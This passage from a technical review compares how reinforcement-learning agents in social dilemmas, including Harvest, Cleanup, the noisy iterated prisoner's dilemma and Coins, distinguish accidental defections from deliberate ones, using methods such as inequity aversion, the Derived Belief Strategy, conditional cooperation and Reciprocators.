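eⱼ(t) = γλ × eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

If γλ is 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 still counts as 0.9 one step later and about 0.35 after ten. Every agent could see the smoothed rewards of all the others.

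Smoothing also makes the effect of α and β larger than it appears from their values. A gap reduces the agent's reward at every step until the gap fades, and with γλ = 0.9 these penalties add up to ten times the first one. The best value of β was only 0.05, but at that value an agent that moves one apple ahead of everyone else loses 0.05 at the first step and about 0.5 in total, half the apple's value.

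### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two video-game worlds, where agents earned 1 point for each apple they ate. The agents used neural networks to choose their moves from a small picture of their surroundings.

In Cleanup, waste builds up in an orchard's water supply and slows the growth of apples until none appear. Any agent can leave the orchard to clean, but it gets no reward for doing so, and any agent can pick the apples that grow as a result. In Harvest, apples grow back faster if other apples are nearby, and a patch picked bare never recovers. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but the group gets more if everyone holds back. In both games, agents can also fire a beam that deducts 50 points from the agent it hits and 1 point from the agent that fires it.

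Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, because making apples grow for the others was the quickest way to stop being ahead of them. This worked only when most of the group was guilty, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that selfish agents could easily exploit the guilty ones. Guilt helped only slightly in Harvest.

Envy had the opposite pattern, helping in Harvest but not in Cleanup, where fining an agent for staying in the orchard does not directly make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, one envious agent out of five was enough to keep the apples growing, because it fined agents that picked too fast and they learned to pick more slowly. The benefit disappeared when the experimenters delayed the envy signal so that it no longer coincided with the overpicking.

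The formula shows why an envious agent fires. With α = 5 and five agents, it loses 1.25 in reward per step for each point another agent is ahead, or 12.5 in total if γλ is 0.9. A fine removes the target's lead but also takes 1 point from the envious agent, putting it another point behind each of the other three agents if they are level with it or ahead. Those three new gaps reduce its reward by 37.5 in total. Firing therefore increases its reward overall once the target is slightly more than three apples ahead, even if the target learns nothing from the fine.

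The target is now about 50 points behind everyone else. If it is envious too, it has a much stronger reason to fire than the first agent had. It cannot tell a fine for overpicking from an unprovoked attack, since both leave the same gap. Hughes and colleagues report that even with moderate punishment, their Harvest groups lost a great deal of reward to fines.

A later experiment suggests that this approach can fail badly. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained seven agents with Hughes's formula and a newer learning algorithm in a similar harvesting game. The agents fired at one another or nearly stopped harvesting, and the group's total averaged −1,935 points, compared with 211 for selfish agents. Results varied enormously between the eight training runs, so the exact average means little, but only fines could have pushed the total below zero.

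### When the gap has an innocent cause

In Harvest, an agent that is far ahead has usually picked too fast. All the agents have the same abilities, an apple is worth the same to each of them, and they can all choose to hold back. Ignoring intent does little harm under these conditions, because a large gap in payoffs is a reasonable sign of behaviour that the group needs to discourage. It may not matter whether an agent emptied a patch out of greed or because it had not yet learned that apples stop growing back, since a fine discourages both.

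Hughes and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which these conditions did not hold. Two agents were in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The agent with fewer could press a button that removed the other's remaining apples but gave it none. Envious agents pressed the button and selfish agents did not. The richer agent had done nothing to deserve this, since the experimenters had placed the apples, and losing them could not teach it to behave better.

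Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, studied what happens when such differences are permanent. In their version of Harvest, five agents earned 0.5 points per apple and five earned 1.5, and a hit from the beam removed an agent from the game for 25 steps. With Hughes's formula, the low earners fell behind whatever they did. Their envy penalty became so large that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples.

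A related method rewards agents for keeping their own and others' rewards in a chosen proportion. With this method, the low earners kept playing. Both groups fired about equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that low earners were deliberately targeting high earners to reduce the gap in rewards.

Comparing payoffs can reverse the roles of victim and exploiter. Demir and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner serves 5 extra years because of an earlier conviction, whatever happens. If this prisoner betrays a partner who stays silent, the betrayer gets 5 years and the partner gets 3. The partner is 2 years better off, so under Hughes's formula the partner would feel guilt towards the betrayer.

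Their remedy is to measure each agent's smoothed reward against its own range:

adjusted reward = (current − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far)

If each sentence is scored against the full range of possible sentences, the betrayer scores 1, the best possible result, and the betrayed partner scores 0. Demir and colleagues combined this adjustment with two other changes in Harvest, and both groups then harvested actively and fired less.

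The adjustment corrects for lasting differences between agents, but it does not identify the cause of a particular shortfall. A lucky find or a slip still produces a gap. Because the range comes from experience, the adjustment can also make a poor result look satisfactory. An agent that others have exploited from the start has never had a high reward, so a poor result can be close to its personal best.

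Other payoff gaps exist only because of when payoffs are compared. In Cleanup, an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor, although it may soon eat the apples its work produced. Mohamed and colleagues found that agents with a strong guilt term stopped eating to avoid getting ahead of the cleaners, and the group harvested nothing. In their version of the method, adding an estimate of each agent's future reward to the comparison roughly doubled the harvest. But when agents could see only part of the map, the estimates misled them and cooperation collapsed.

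In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) also replaced past rewards with future ones, arguing that judging by past outcomes causes problems when chance plays a large part. Their agents earned more reward, distributed more equally, than agents using Hughes's formula. Future rewards can show that a gap is temporary, but not whether anyone meant to cause it.

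### The case for ignoring causes

To compare payoffs, an agent needs only one running total for each member of the group. It does not have to predict what the others will do or work out what they want. Hughes and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a method that does not model other agents' behaviour is easier to use in complicated worlds and large groups.

Such an agent is also hard to persuade, because it ignores a partner's claim that a defection was an accident and ignores even an honest apology.

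A partner can still get around the rule in other ways. Hughes's agents could see everyone's rewards, which is easy to arrange in a simulation but rarely possible elsewhere. Mohamed and colleagues avoid this requirement by having each agent estimate how rewarding an event would have been for itself and assume it is worth the same to others. That works less well if others value things differently, and a partner who can hide its gains will not provoke envy at all. A partner who harms both sides equally will not provoke it either. If a partner destroys 5 of an agent's apples and 5 of its own, the gap between them stays the same, so the envy term gives the agent no reason to respond, even if the partner did it on purpose.

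Hughes and colleagues do not mention intentions in their discussion. Their introduction cites Falk and Fischbacher's theory of reciprocity, which takes intentions into account, but they built their agents on the Fehr and Schmidt model instead. They come closest to the issue in their list of the method's limitations, where they write that their agents rely on outcomes instead of predictions, a known problem in environments with a lot of randomness. They also warn that the mix of envious and guilty agents needs particular care in games that treat players unequally, a problem that Demir and colleagues later demonstrated.

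## A tournament program of 2005 that sorted accidents from intended defections

The agents in the previous section could not tell a slip from a deliberate defection. The Derived Belief Strategy (DBS), a program that Tsz-Chiu Au and Dana Nau wrote for a 2005 competition, tries to tell them apart by comparing each of its partner's actions with the partner's earlier behaviour. Au and Nau wrote its procedure by hand, but DBS learns about each partner during the game.

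### How the program detects a slip

Au and Nau call their method symbolic noise detection. DBS describes its partner with four rules, one for each possible result of the previous round: both cooperated, both defected, only DBS defected, or only the partner defected. Each rule gives the probability that the partner will cooperate next. DBS starts each game with four default rules that describe a tit-for-tat player, and uses them until there is evidence against them.

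The program then handles the evidence in four steps:

1. If the partner responds in the same way three times in a row to the same situation, DBS adopts that response as a firm rule, with a probability of 0 or 1. Au and Nau call the required number the promotion threshold.
2. If the partner breaks a firm rule, DBS keeps the rule, counts one violation, and goes on choosing its moves as if nothing had changed.
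3. If the partner follows the rule the next time the situation arises, the count returns to zero, and DBS in effect classes the breach as a slip.
4. If the count reaches the violation threshold, which was 4 in the best version, DBS concludes that the partner has changed its strategy. It demotes its firm rules to defaults and starts learning new ones.

DBS discards all its defaults when the number of breaches exceeds the rejection threshold of three, or as soon as a newly learned rule contradicts one of them. Where it has neither a firm rule nor a default, it uses an average of the partner's past responses, weighted toward recent ones.

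Au and Nau did not rely on such averages alone, because a few slips close together can distort them. With the weights used in the competition, one defection after a long run of mutual cooperation cuts the estimated chance of cooperation from almost 1 to about 0.75. At a noise level of 10 per cent, slips occur in two consecutive rounds in 84 per cent of 200-round games, in three in 16 per cent, and in four in about 2 per cent. A high violation threshold protects the model against these clusters but slows its response when the partner really has changed.

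The procedure also handles noise in DBS's own moves. Programs in the competition weren't told when noise had changed their own moves, so a tit-for-tat partner's retaliation looked like an unprovoked defection. DBS tolerated the retaliation in the same way, so the two programs didn't go on exchanging defections.

### How it chooses a move

To choose its next move, DBS searches the tree of possible future rounds for the move that leads to the highest expected total, assuming that its current model will stay correct. If p is the modelled chance that the partner cooperates next, the two options are worth

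cooperate: p × (3 + V₁) + (1 − p) × (0 + V₂)

defect: p × (5 + V₃) + (1 − p) × (1 + V₄)

where each V is the most that DBS can expect to earn in the remaining rounds after that result. The competition version looked 60 rounds ahead. A full tree of that size would be far too large to search, but the model depends only on the previous round, so the program needs just four values for each future round and can calculate them backwards from the last.

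The search leads DBS to cooperate with a player it models as tit-for-tat and to defect against one it models as a constant defector, so it needs no separate rule for forgiveness or retaliation. It forgives a defection by leaving its model of the other player unchanged, and it retaliates when a revised model makes defection more profitable.

### One slip and one change of strategy

The Axelrod library, a free software collection, includes a version of DBS that looks five rounds ahead. The table shows how this version plays two ten-round games against a partner that starts by playing tit-for-tat. In round 5, the partner defects by accident in the first game and switches to permanent defection in the second. There is no other noise.

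| Round | Game 1: partner | Game 1: DBS | Game 2: partner | Game 2: DBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| 5 | defects (slip) | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| 6 | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| 7 | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| 8 | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| 9 | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |
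| 10 | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |

By the end of round 4, the partner has cooperated three times after mutual cooperation, so DBS adopts this as a firm rule. The defection in round 5 breaks the rule and raises its violation count to 1 in both games. In the first game, the partner copies DBS's cooperation in round 6, and in round 7 it again cooperates after mutual cooperation, which resets the count. Together the two players earn 59 points, compared with 54 for two tit-for-tat players after the same slip.

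In the second game, the violation count never rises above 1, because the two players never again cooperate in the same round. The partner's later defections break a different default rule, that a tit-for-tat player cooperates after DBS has cooperated. After round 8, the partner has broken default rules four times, which is over the limit. It has also defected three times in a row in the same situation, which is enough for a new firm rule. DBS discards the defaults and defects from round 9. It earns 14 points in the ten rounds, while a tit-for-tat player, retaliating from round 6, would have earned 17.

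In round 6, DBS behaves identically in the two games because the evidence up to then is the same. It eventually detects whether the new behaviour persists, which is a useful sign of intent but not the same thing. DBS has no model of its partner's goals. It disregards a constant defector's accidental cooperation in the same way as an accidental defection.

### The 2005 competition

The noisy category of the 2005 competition had 165 programs and a noise level of 10 per cent. The organisers supplied eight, and 36 participants submitted the rest, up to 20 each. Every program played 200 rounds against every program, including itself, and the organisers ran the tournament five times.

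Au and Nau entered nine versions of DBS. All nine finished in the top 25, and seven took places 3 to 9. The best, DBSz, averaged 408.0 points a game, behind BWIN with 433.8 and IMM01 with 414.1. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row, came 30th with 388.4, and tit-for-tat came 33rd with 388.2.

The two programs ahead of DBSz each had 19 helpers. Three participants had each submitted one "master" and 19 "slaves", which recognised each other by a prearranged series of opening moves. The master then defected while the slaves cooperated, which gave the master 5 points a round. Against other programs, the slaves defected to keep those programs' scores down. BWIN's whole team averaged only 379.9 points, and IMM01's averaged 351.7.

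In *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance*, Au (2006) recalculated the scores without some of the slaves. DBSz overtook IMM01 with three slaves removed from each team, and overtook BWIN with nine removed. Each step raised DBSz's average by 3.9 points and BWIN's by only 0.33. DBSz had earned about 260 points a game against slaves, close to the score for mutual defection, and about 530 against most other programs.

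Au had also submitted 20 programs, which might also have helped one another. When Au left out 18 of them, most other entrants' scores fell, which suggests that these programs had cooperated widely rather than favouring one master program. DBSz still earned about 530 points against many programs by other participants.

The results against the 105 programs outside the three teams show where its advantage came from. The last column can be calculated from the other four and the usual payoffs.

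| Program | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the program defected | Both defected | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBSz | 54% | 15% | 13% | 19% | 2.46 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 55% | 20% | 11% | 14% | 2.34 |
| Tit-for-tat | 33% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 2.26 |

DBSz achieved mutual cooperation about as often as tit-for-two-tats, but partners exploited it less often. A fixed tolerance for defections was enough to sustain cooperation, and DBSz's model of its partner helped it stop tolerating defections when that tolerance was losing it points.

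Au and Nau also entered a program that learned from weighted averages without symbolic noise detection. It finished around 30th in three runs and around 70th in the other two. They blame the averages for these rankings, but the program also had a separate forgiveness rule, so the comparison was not exact.

### Random, changing and deceptive partners

DBS works best when its partner follows clear rules that depend on the previous round and rarely change. Au and Nau argue that such partners are common because predictable players are easier to cooperate with.

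DBS may infer false rules from a partner that plays at random, because any three coin tosses have a one in four chance of coming out the same, and three matching moves are enough for the program to adopt a rule. The best reply to a random partner is to defect every time, but Au reports that DBSz did this only after rejecting its initial assumption that the partner was playing tit-for-tat. It therefore scored slightly less than GRIM, a program that defects for ever after its partner's first defection. DBSz also earned less than a random player did against tit-for-two-tats, whose behaviour depends on the two previous rounds and so cannot be fully described by four rules based on one round.

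DBS's model of a partner goes out of date if the partner keeps changing. DBS also ignores how its own moves affect a partner that is learning, because its search assumes that the model will hold for the rest of the game. Au and Nau acknowledge that this assumption is false but found that it usually led to good moves.

They were more concerned about a "hypocrite", a partner that mostly plays tit-for-tat but occasionally defects without provocation. DBS cannot distinguish these defections from slips. In the library's code, if a partner defects in every third round from round 5 and there is no noise, DBS never retaliates, because each defection raises the violation count to 1 and two rounds of good behaviour return it to zero. The partner averages about 3.67 points a round and DBS gets 2.

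Keeping a running total of defections would expose such a partner. Hutter (2023), in *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes a version of tit-for-tat that compares the number of unprovoked defections with the number that noise should produce. After 100 acts of cooperation at 10 per cent noise, a well-meaning partner should have defected about 10 times, with a standard deviation of 3. A player using Hutter's rule forgives every defection while the total is less than two standard deviations above the expected number, here up to 15. The one-in-three hypocrite would have defected about 33 times. A careful hypocrite can still hide some defections, but the share that goes unpunished shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer.

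### Later tournaments

Researchers have used the Axelrod library to test DBS against many more programs. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times. At 5 per cent noise, DBS came first with an average of 2.57 points a round, ahead of a small neural network trained on noisy games, which averaged 2.53. Without noise, DBS came 12th, behind eleven trained strategies. They also report that DBS, with thresholds chosen for 10 per cent noise, did not win at 1 per cent.

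Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, also varied the opponents, drawing random groups from 195 strategies. In 1,150 tournaments with noise of up to 10 per cent, DBS had the best median rank, winning at least half of those it entered. Its success depends on noise being that low. In an earlier version of the study, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) found that DBS was not among the top 15 in noisy tournaments, whether they included every noise level up to 100 per cent or only those below 50 per cent. When slips are that common, even a partner with firm rules seldom appears to follow them.

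Hutter's results cast some doubt on whether symbolic noise detection explains the success of DBS. Against the library's 239 strategies, DBS was the strongest existing program at noise levels from 1 to 10 per cent, but a simpler program that Hutter wrote did better. Hutter's program models the partner with averages alone, the method that Au and Nau had found inadequate. Averages may work better in this program because it has a longer memory. The latest response could make up a quarter of the estimate in the 2005 averages, but it makes up about a hundredth in Hutter's once the game is long enough, so a cluster of slips has little effect. Hutter's program also uses the actual noise level and calculates future payoffs more exactly, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement is due to memory.

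Hutter also found that DBS fails to cooperate reliably with a copy of itself. In 2005, most versions had cooperated with one another, earning DBSz about 580 points a game. The difference is probably that programs in the library can see when their own moves have slipped, while those in the competition could not. This would let DBS learn that its copy tolerates defections, calculate that defecting scores more, and exploit the copy until it stops tolerating the defections and both defect.

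### Learning intentions from examples of play

DBS starts each game knowing nothing about its partner. In *Intention recognition promotes the emergence of cooperation* (2011) and *Corpus-based intention recognition in cooperation dilemmas* (2012), The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and Francisco Santos studied agents that bring knowledge from earlier games. In the second paper, an agent has a corpus of example games played by known strategies. It compares its partner's recent moves with these examples, infers which strategy the partner is probably following, and chooses its reply accordingly.

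Han and colleagues placed these agents in simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. The agents did better than well-known strategies such as tit-for-tat, even when players made errors and recognising intentions slightly reduced the agents' payoffs. They resisted constant defectors, but part of their success came from exploiting unconditional cooperators. DBS rarely exploits them, because it starts with the assumption that its partner will retaliate and never defects to test that assumption.

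A corpus can let an agent skip the rounds that DBS needs to learn rules, if it contains strategies like the partner's. If the partner's strategy is unfamiliar, the agent may match it to the wrong example. "Intention" here means only the plan behind a series of moves. An agent that recognises tit-for-tat can predict that its partner will defect after it does, but it has not learned whether the partner wants to harm it.

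## Judging a partner by rewards received or by actions taken

The Derived Belief Strategy could count defections because every move in the prisoner's dilemma is either cooperation or defection. In a video game, cooperating takes a long series of small movements, none of which is labelled as cooperation or defection, so an agent needs other evidence of whether its partner is cooperating. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) compared two kinds of evidence in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*. One of their agents looked at its own rewards, and the other estimated the likely effects of its partner's actions. They called the second approach intention-based.

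### Cooperating while rewards are high enough

The outcome-based agent first learns two policies through self-play, training with a copy of itself. In selfish self-play, each copy receives only its own reward and learns to defect. In prosocial self-play, each copy also receives the other's reward and learns to cooperate. When the agent later meets an unknown partner, it only has to choose between these two policies at each step.

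It cooperates as long as its average reward so far is above a threshold:

T = (1 − α) × ρCC + α × ρCD

Here ρCC is the agent's average reward per step when both players cooperate, and ρCD is its average when it cooperates and the partner defects. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, these averages are 3 and 0. With α = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7. Peysakhovich and Lerer named this rule consequentialist conditional cooperation.

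Suppose Ana and Ben both follow this rule, and Ana defects by mistake in round 3, as in the earlier table for tit-for-tat. Ben's average drops to 2, so he defects in round 4. He gets 5 points and Ana gets 0, which brings both averages to 2.75, and they cooperate again from round 5. Two tit-for-tat players would have kept taking turns to defect. But if Ana's mistake comes in round 2, Ben's retaliation leaves both averages at 2.67, just under the threshold. Both then defect permanently, because mutual defection earns each of them only 1 point a round and their averages keep falling.

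Peysakhovich and Lerer proved two guarantees about the long run:

- If the partner always follows the cooperative policy, both players' average rewards approach the rate for mutual cooperation.
- If the partner's behaviour keeps the agent's average below T, the partner's own average ends up no higher than the rate for mutual defection.

The proofs assume that the game is reward-ergodic, meaning that for any pair of policies, the long-run average reward is the same whatever the starting position. Harvest would not qualify if it went on indefinitely, because a player who starts in an orchard with no apples left never earns anything.

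The second guarantee does not cover a partner who defects only occasionally. If Ben defects in slightly less than one round in ten, Ana's average stays above 2.7, so she never retaliates, while Ben averages almost 3.2. A good record also lets a partner exploit the agent later. After 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, Ben can defect 12 times before Ana responds, and after 1,000 rounds he can defect 112 times.

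A partner that has lost the agent's cooperation can win it back sooner by giving the agent extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize". Unlike a claim to have meant well, this apology may require the partner to give something up, and it works only if the agent's rewards improve.

### Allowing for bad luck

Ana's slip in round 2 shows that a fixed threshold is too strict early in a game, when one bad result greatly affects the average. In their experiments, Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore calculated a new threshold for every step. The agent simulates many games between two cooperators and many in which a defector exploits a cooperator. It replaces the average for mutual cooperation with a low percentile, such as the total that only one in ten cooperative games falls below. A cooperative partner with ordinary bad luck will then usually stay above the threshold.

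The same method allows for slips if the simulated games contain them. At 10 per cent execution noise, a player who always means to cooperate averages 2.89 points a round with a partner who means to do the same, and 0.41 with one who always means to defect. With α = 0.1, the long-run threshold is then about 2.64. A partner who always means to cooperate and slips at the usual rate will stay above this threshold in the long run, although the agent never identifies which defections were slips.

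The agent also needs no information about what its partner does. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested this in Fishery, a game in which two agents on opposite sides of a lake cannot see each other. Fish appear at random on each side and swim across, maturing on the way. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature fish 3, so the agents do best together if each lets the young fish mature for the other to catch. An agent that catches few mature fish may have a greedy partner, or few fish may have appeared on the far side.

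They trained 50 pairs of agents and had them play 1,000-step games with partners they had not trained with. The outcome-based agents kept cooperating with cooperators and with one another, but soon stopped cooperating with defectors.

### Estimating what the partner stood to gain

The action-based agent came from an earlier paper by the same two researchers. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, called it approximate Markov tit-for-tat. It uses the same two policies but has a different rule for switching between them:

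1. The agent compares its partner's action with the action that the cooperative policy would have chosen in the partner's place.
2. If the two differ, the agent simulates the game many times from each action, with both players cooperating afterwards. The difference in the partner's average total reward is the partner's debit for that step.
3. The agent adds each debit to a running total and cooperates while the total is below a limit.
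4. When the total passes the limit, the agent defects for long enough to cost the partner more than it gained. It then clears the total and cooperates again.

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator earns 5 points instead of 3, so each defection adds 2 to the debit. With a limit of 3, the agent tolerates one defection and responds to the second, when the total reaches 4. To make the partner lose at least 1.2 times what the partner gained, the agent must defect for three rounds, because the partner loses 2 points in each round of mutual defection.

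Because the debit depends on the value of an action, the partner does not have to cooperate exactly as the agent would. Lerer and Peysakhovich showed why this matters in Coins, a game in which two players collect coins of two colours on a grid. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but the partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's colour. A partner that takes an unexpected route to its own coin gains almost nothing by it, so its debit stays near zero. The researchers also built an agent that defects permanently once its partner makes any move that differs from the cooperative policy. Two of these agents averaged 2 points each, the same as two defectors. Two agents using debits averaged 63, and two unconditional cooperators averaged 68.

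The debit agent also influenced partners that were still learning. A selfish learner trained with an unconditional cooperator learned to take the cooperator's coins, but one trained with the debit agent learned to leave the debit agent's coins alone.

The debit measures what the partner gains, not what the agent loses. If a partner lost reward by harming the agent, its debit would be negative, and the agent would count this in the partner's favour. The rule is designed to detect exploitation and could therefore miss spite altogether.

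### When most goals cost nothing

Peysakhovich and Lerer compared the two agents in the Pong Players' Dilemma, a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gets 1 point and the other loses 2. Cooperators hit the ball gently back and forth, while selfish players try to score. In the risky version, a player who concedes a goal has a 10 per cent chance of losing 20 points and otherwise loses nothing, so the expected loss is still 2.

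Two scores summarise how well each agent did:

- Safety is the agent's reward against a defector, minus what a defector would earn against the same opponent. A score of zero means that the agent loses no more than it would by defecting.
- Incentive is what a partner earns by always cooperating with the agent, minus what it earns by always defecting. A positive score means that cooperating pays better.

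| Agent | Safety | Incentive | Safety (risky) | Incentive (risky) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | −18.4 | −12.3 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Judges by rewards | −4.6 | 3.3 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Judges by actions | −5.2 | 2.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

The simpler outcome-based rule seemed sufficient in the ordinary version, where the two conditional agents performed about equally well. In the risky version, partners could exploit the agent that used this rule, earning 5.7 points more by defecting than by cooperating.

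These games lasted 1,000 steps, which was too short for the agent to detect a defector reliably from its rewards. In the ordinary version, an unconditional cooperator lost about 24 points a game to a defector, or roughly 12 goals. In the risky version, there is a 28 per cent chance that none of 12 goals loses the agent any points, and then its rewards contain no sign of defection. The long-run guarantees still hold, but the agent would need much longer games to benefit from them. The action-based agent did not have to wait for a loss, because it estimated the value of each move when the partner made it.

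However, the action-based agent did worse with a copy of itself. In the risky version, two action-based agents averaged −3.6 points each, compared with −0.2 for two outcome-based agents and −5.8 for two defectors. The action-based agents must often have retaliated against partners that had meant to cooperate. Errors in the simulations may partly explain this, since a rare loss of 20 points can distort an average unless the agent simulates many games.

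### Why a slip still looks like a choice

Peysakhovich and Lerer illustrate the difference between the two rules with the experiment in which people chose a die to divide money. An outcome-based agent would treat the allocator as a defector after an unfair roll, whichever die the allocator had picked. An action-based agent would judge the allocator by the choice of die and ignore the roll.

The action-based rule corrects for chance that comes between a player's action and its result, as in the dice game and risky Pong. It does not correct for slips, where chance comes between the choice and the action. If noise turns Ben's cooperation into defection, Ana sees a defection and adds 2 to his debit, as she would if he had chosen to defect. Mahadew and Shock trace this problem to the usual setup of the repeated prisoner's dilemma for reinforcement learning. That setup describes the game by the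 actions that took effect, so it cannot represent an intention that differs from the action.

The outcome-based rule can handle slips better than the action-based one. At 10 per cent noise, a partner who always means to cooperate slips about twice every 20 rounds. With a limit of 3, the action-based agent will punish this partner roughly as often. A higher limit only delays the punishment, because old debits never expire.

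Two action-based agents can also get stuck in a cycle. Suppose Ben slips twice and Ana defects for three rounds. Ben's rule doesn't record that he provoked her, so after two of those rounds the debit against her passes his limit and he starts three rounds of punishment. Ana finishes punishing him, sees him defecting, and starts again. With these settings, the cycle continues until another slip breaks it. A designer could reduce the problem by subtracting 0.2 from the debit each round, the amount that slips should add on average. Hutter's version of tit-for-tat makes a similar correction.

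The rule also fails to detect causes other than slips. The agent's simulations use what it knows about the game, which may be more than the partner knew, and they assume that the partner could have taken the cooperative action. If Ana sees only that no comments arrived, she will estimate that Ben gained a free afternoon, whether he was exploiting her, in hospital or obeying the audit rule.

The rule therefore measures one part of intent, the expected gain from an action. It does not show whether the partner chose the action, foresaw its effects or had an alternative.

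### Reasons to use both kinds of evidence

Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that agents will need to combine the two signals, because each works in conditions where the other fails. Judging by actions lets an agent respond before any harm occurs, and it does not require the game to be ergodic. But it takes a lot of computation and very accurate estimates, and it may be impossible if the partner's actions are hidden, as in Fishery. Judging by rewards takes little computation and works without seeing the partner, but it can be slow when luck plays a large part.

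Their other reason is that people often give outcomes more weight than an optimal strategy would, so an agent that deals with people will need more than a theoretically optimal rule.

Another reason to record rewards even when actions are visible is that an agent can compare its rewards with its simulations and detect problems that neither would reveal alone. If the simulations show a partner cooperating but the agent's rewards keep falling below what cooperation should bring, either the simulations are wrong or the partner is doing something the agent cannot see.

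### Learning which actions help or harm

Later researchers mostly developed the action-based approach, replacing simulations with estimates learned during play. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained "imitators" to match their partners' niceness. They measured a partner's niceness with a neural network that estimated how much each of the partner's actions would raise or lower the imitator's future reward. The imitator then lost reward in proportion to the squared difference between its own recent niceness and its partner's. Older actions counted for less, so the imitator gradually stopped responding to them.

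In Coins, the network gave an average score of −0.35 to taking the other player's coin and about zero to taking one's own. In one game that Eccles and colleagues examined closely, it also gave negative scores to steps towards the other player's coin. The imitator could therefore lower its partner's score before any harm had occurred, but an accidental step towards that coin would have lowered the score just as much.

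Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that approximate Markov tit-for-tat performs better than their own method in Coins, where its sharp switches between cooperation and defection give the partner a clearer signal to learn from. They designed their method for games that are hard to simulate, offer several ways to cooperate, or allow degrees of cooperation. Their method raised the rewards of groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest.

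Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, also use a network that identifies defections by how much they reduce the agent's reward. Their agent fines a partner more for worse defections and fines less often if earlier fines did not reduce the partner's defections.

The agent learns whether punishment changes its partner's behaviour, which helps it decide whether to punish but does not reveal why the partner defected. Fines cannot deter slips that occur at a fixed rate, so if slips are common, the agent will gradually stop punishing them, which could be useful. But it will also stop punishing an exploiter who ignores fines. The method counts fines as working whenever defections are rarer than a set tolerance, so the agent keeps punishing a partner whose only defections are rare slips.

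### Keeping a balance of influence

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, took the idea of a running debit and made it work in both directions. Their agents, called Reciprocators, estimate how much each action changes the other player's expected reward, compared with what the actor usually does. A Reciprocator's balance with its partner changes at every step:

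new balance = old balance + partner's influence on the agent − agent's influence on the partner

The agent then receives an extra reward equal to its previous balance multiplied by its current influence on the partner. If the balance is −2 and defecting would lower the partner's expected reward by 1.5, defecting adds 3 to the agent's reward. If the balance is +2, the same action subtracts 3. Retaliating moves a negative balance back towards zero, so the agent does not keep punishing the same offence.

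In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, selfish learners averaged −1.98 points against one another and −1.06 against a Reciprocator. In Coins, two Reciprocators quickly learned to collect only their own coins.

A Reciprocator cannot distinguish slips from deliberate defections, because it calculates influence from the actions that took effect. Its standard of comparison also works against the partners who most deserve forgiveness, since the balance falls furthest after the defections that are most likely to be accidental. The earlier partner who means to cooperate 95 per cent of the time at 10 per cent noise actually cooperates in 86 per cent of rounds. This gives a cooperating agent an average of 2.58 points, so a defection has an immediate influence of −2.58. For a partner who means to cooperate only half the time, the figure is −1.5. Yet 68 per cent of the first partner's defections are slips,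 compared with 10 per cent of the second's.

The damage is temporary. Each time the first partner cooperates, it does slightly better than its own average and adds 0.42 to the balance, so about six cooperative rounds make up for one defection. In the long run, slips at the usual rate have no net effect on the balance.

Deliberate defections cancel out in the same way once the agent expects them. A partner who always defects eventually has no measured influence, and the balance stops falling. The agent's ordinary reward still favours defecting against such a partner, but the extra reward no longer encourages retaliation. Zhou and colleagues slow this process by learning the partner's usual behaviour from several past games, which also makes the standard harder to manipulate.

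They observed a related problem with a partner that had learned to cooperate reliably. Its cooperation no longer counted as a positive influence, so the Reciprocator's extra reward faded and it began to exploit the partner. The balance then shifted until cooperation was advantageous again, and the two agents kept repeating this cycle.

### Putting oneself in the partner's place

The Reciprocators could see every player's rewards. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sees only its own. The agent learns to predict how its partner will respond to each action it might take. It then estimates how good the result would be for the partner by calculating how good it would be for itself if the two swapped places. Adding this estimate to the value of its own reward produces a cooperative policy, and subtracting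 it produces a policy that tries to harm the partner.

An agent that always followed the cooperative policy was easy to exploit. In a prisoner's dilemma with a top payoff of 4 instead of 5, it averaged 0.7 points a round against a selfish learner, which averaged 3.7. Morri and colleagues therefore added a switching rule adapted from approximate Markov tit-for-tat. At each step, the agent calculates

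shortfall = value expected from a cooperative partner − value after the partner's actual action

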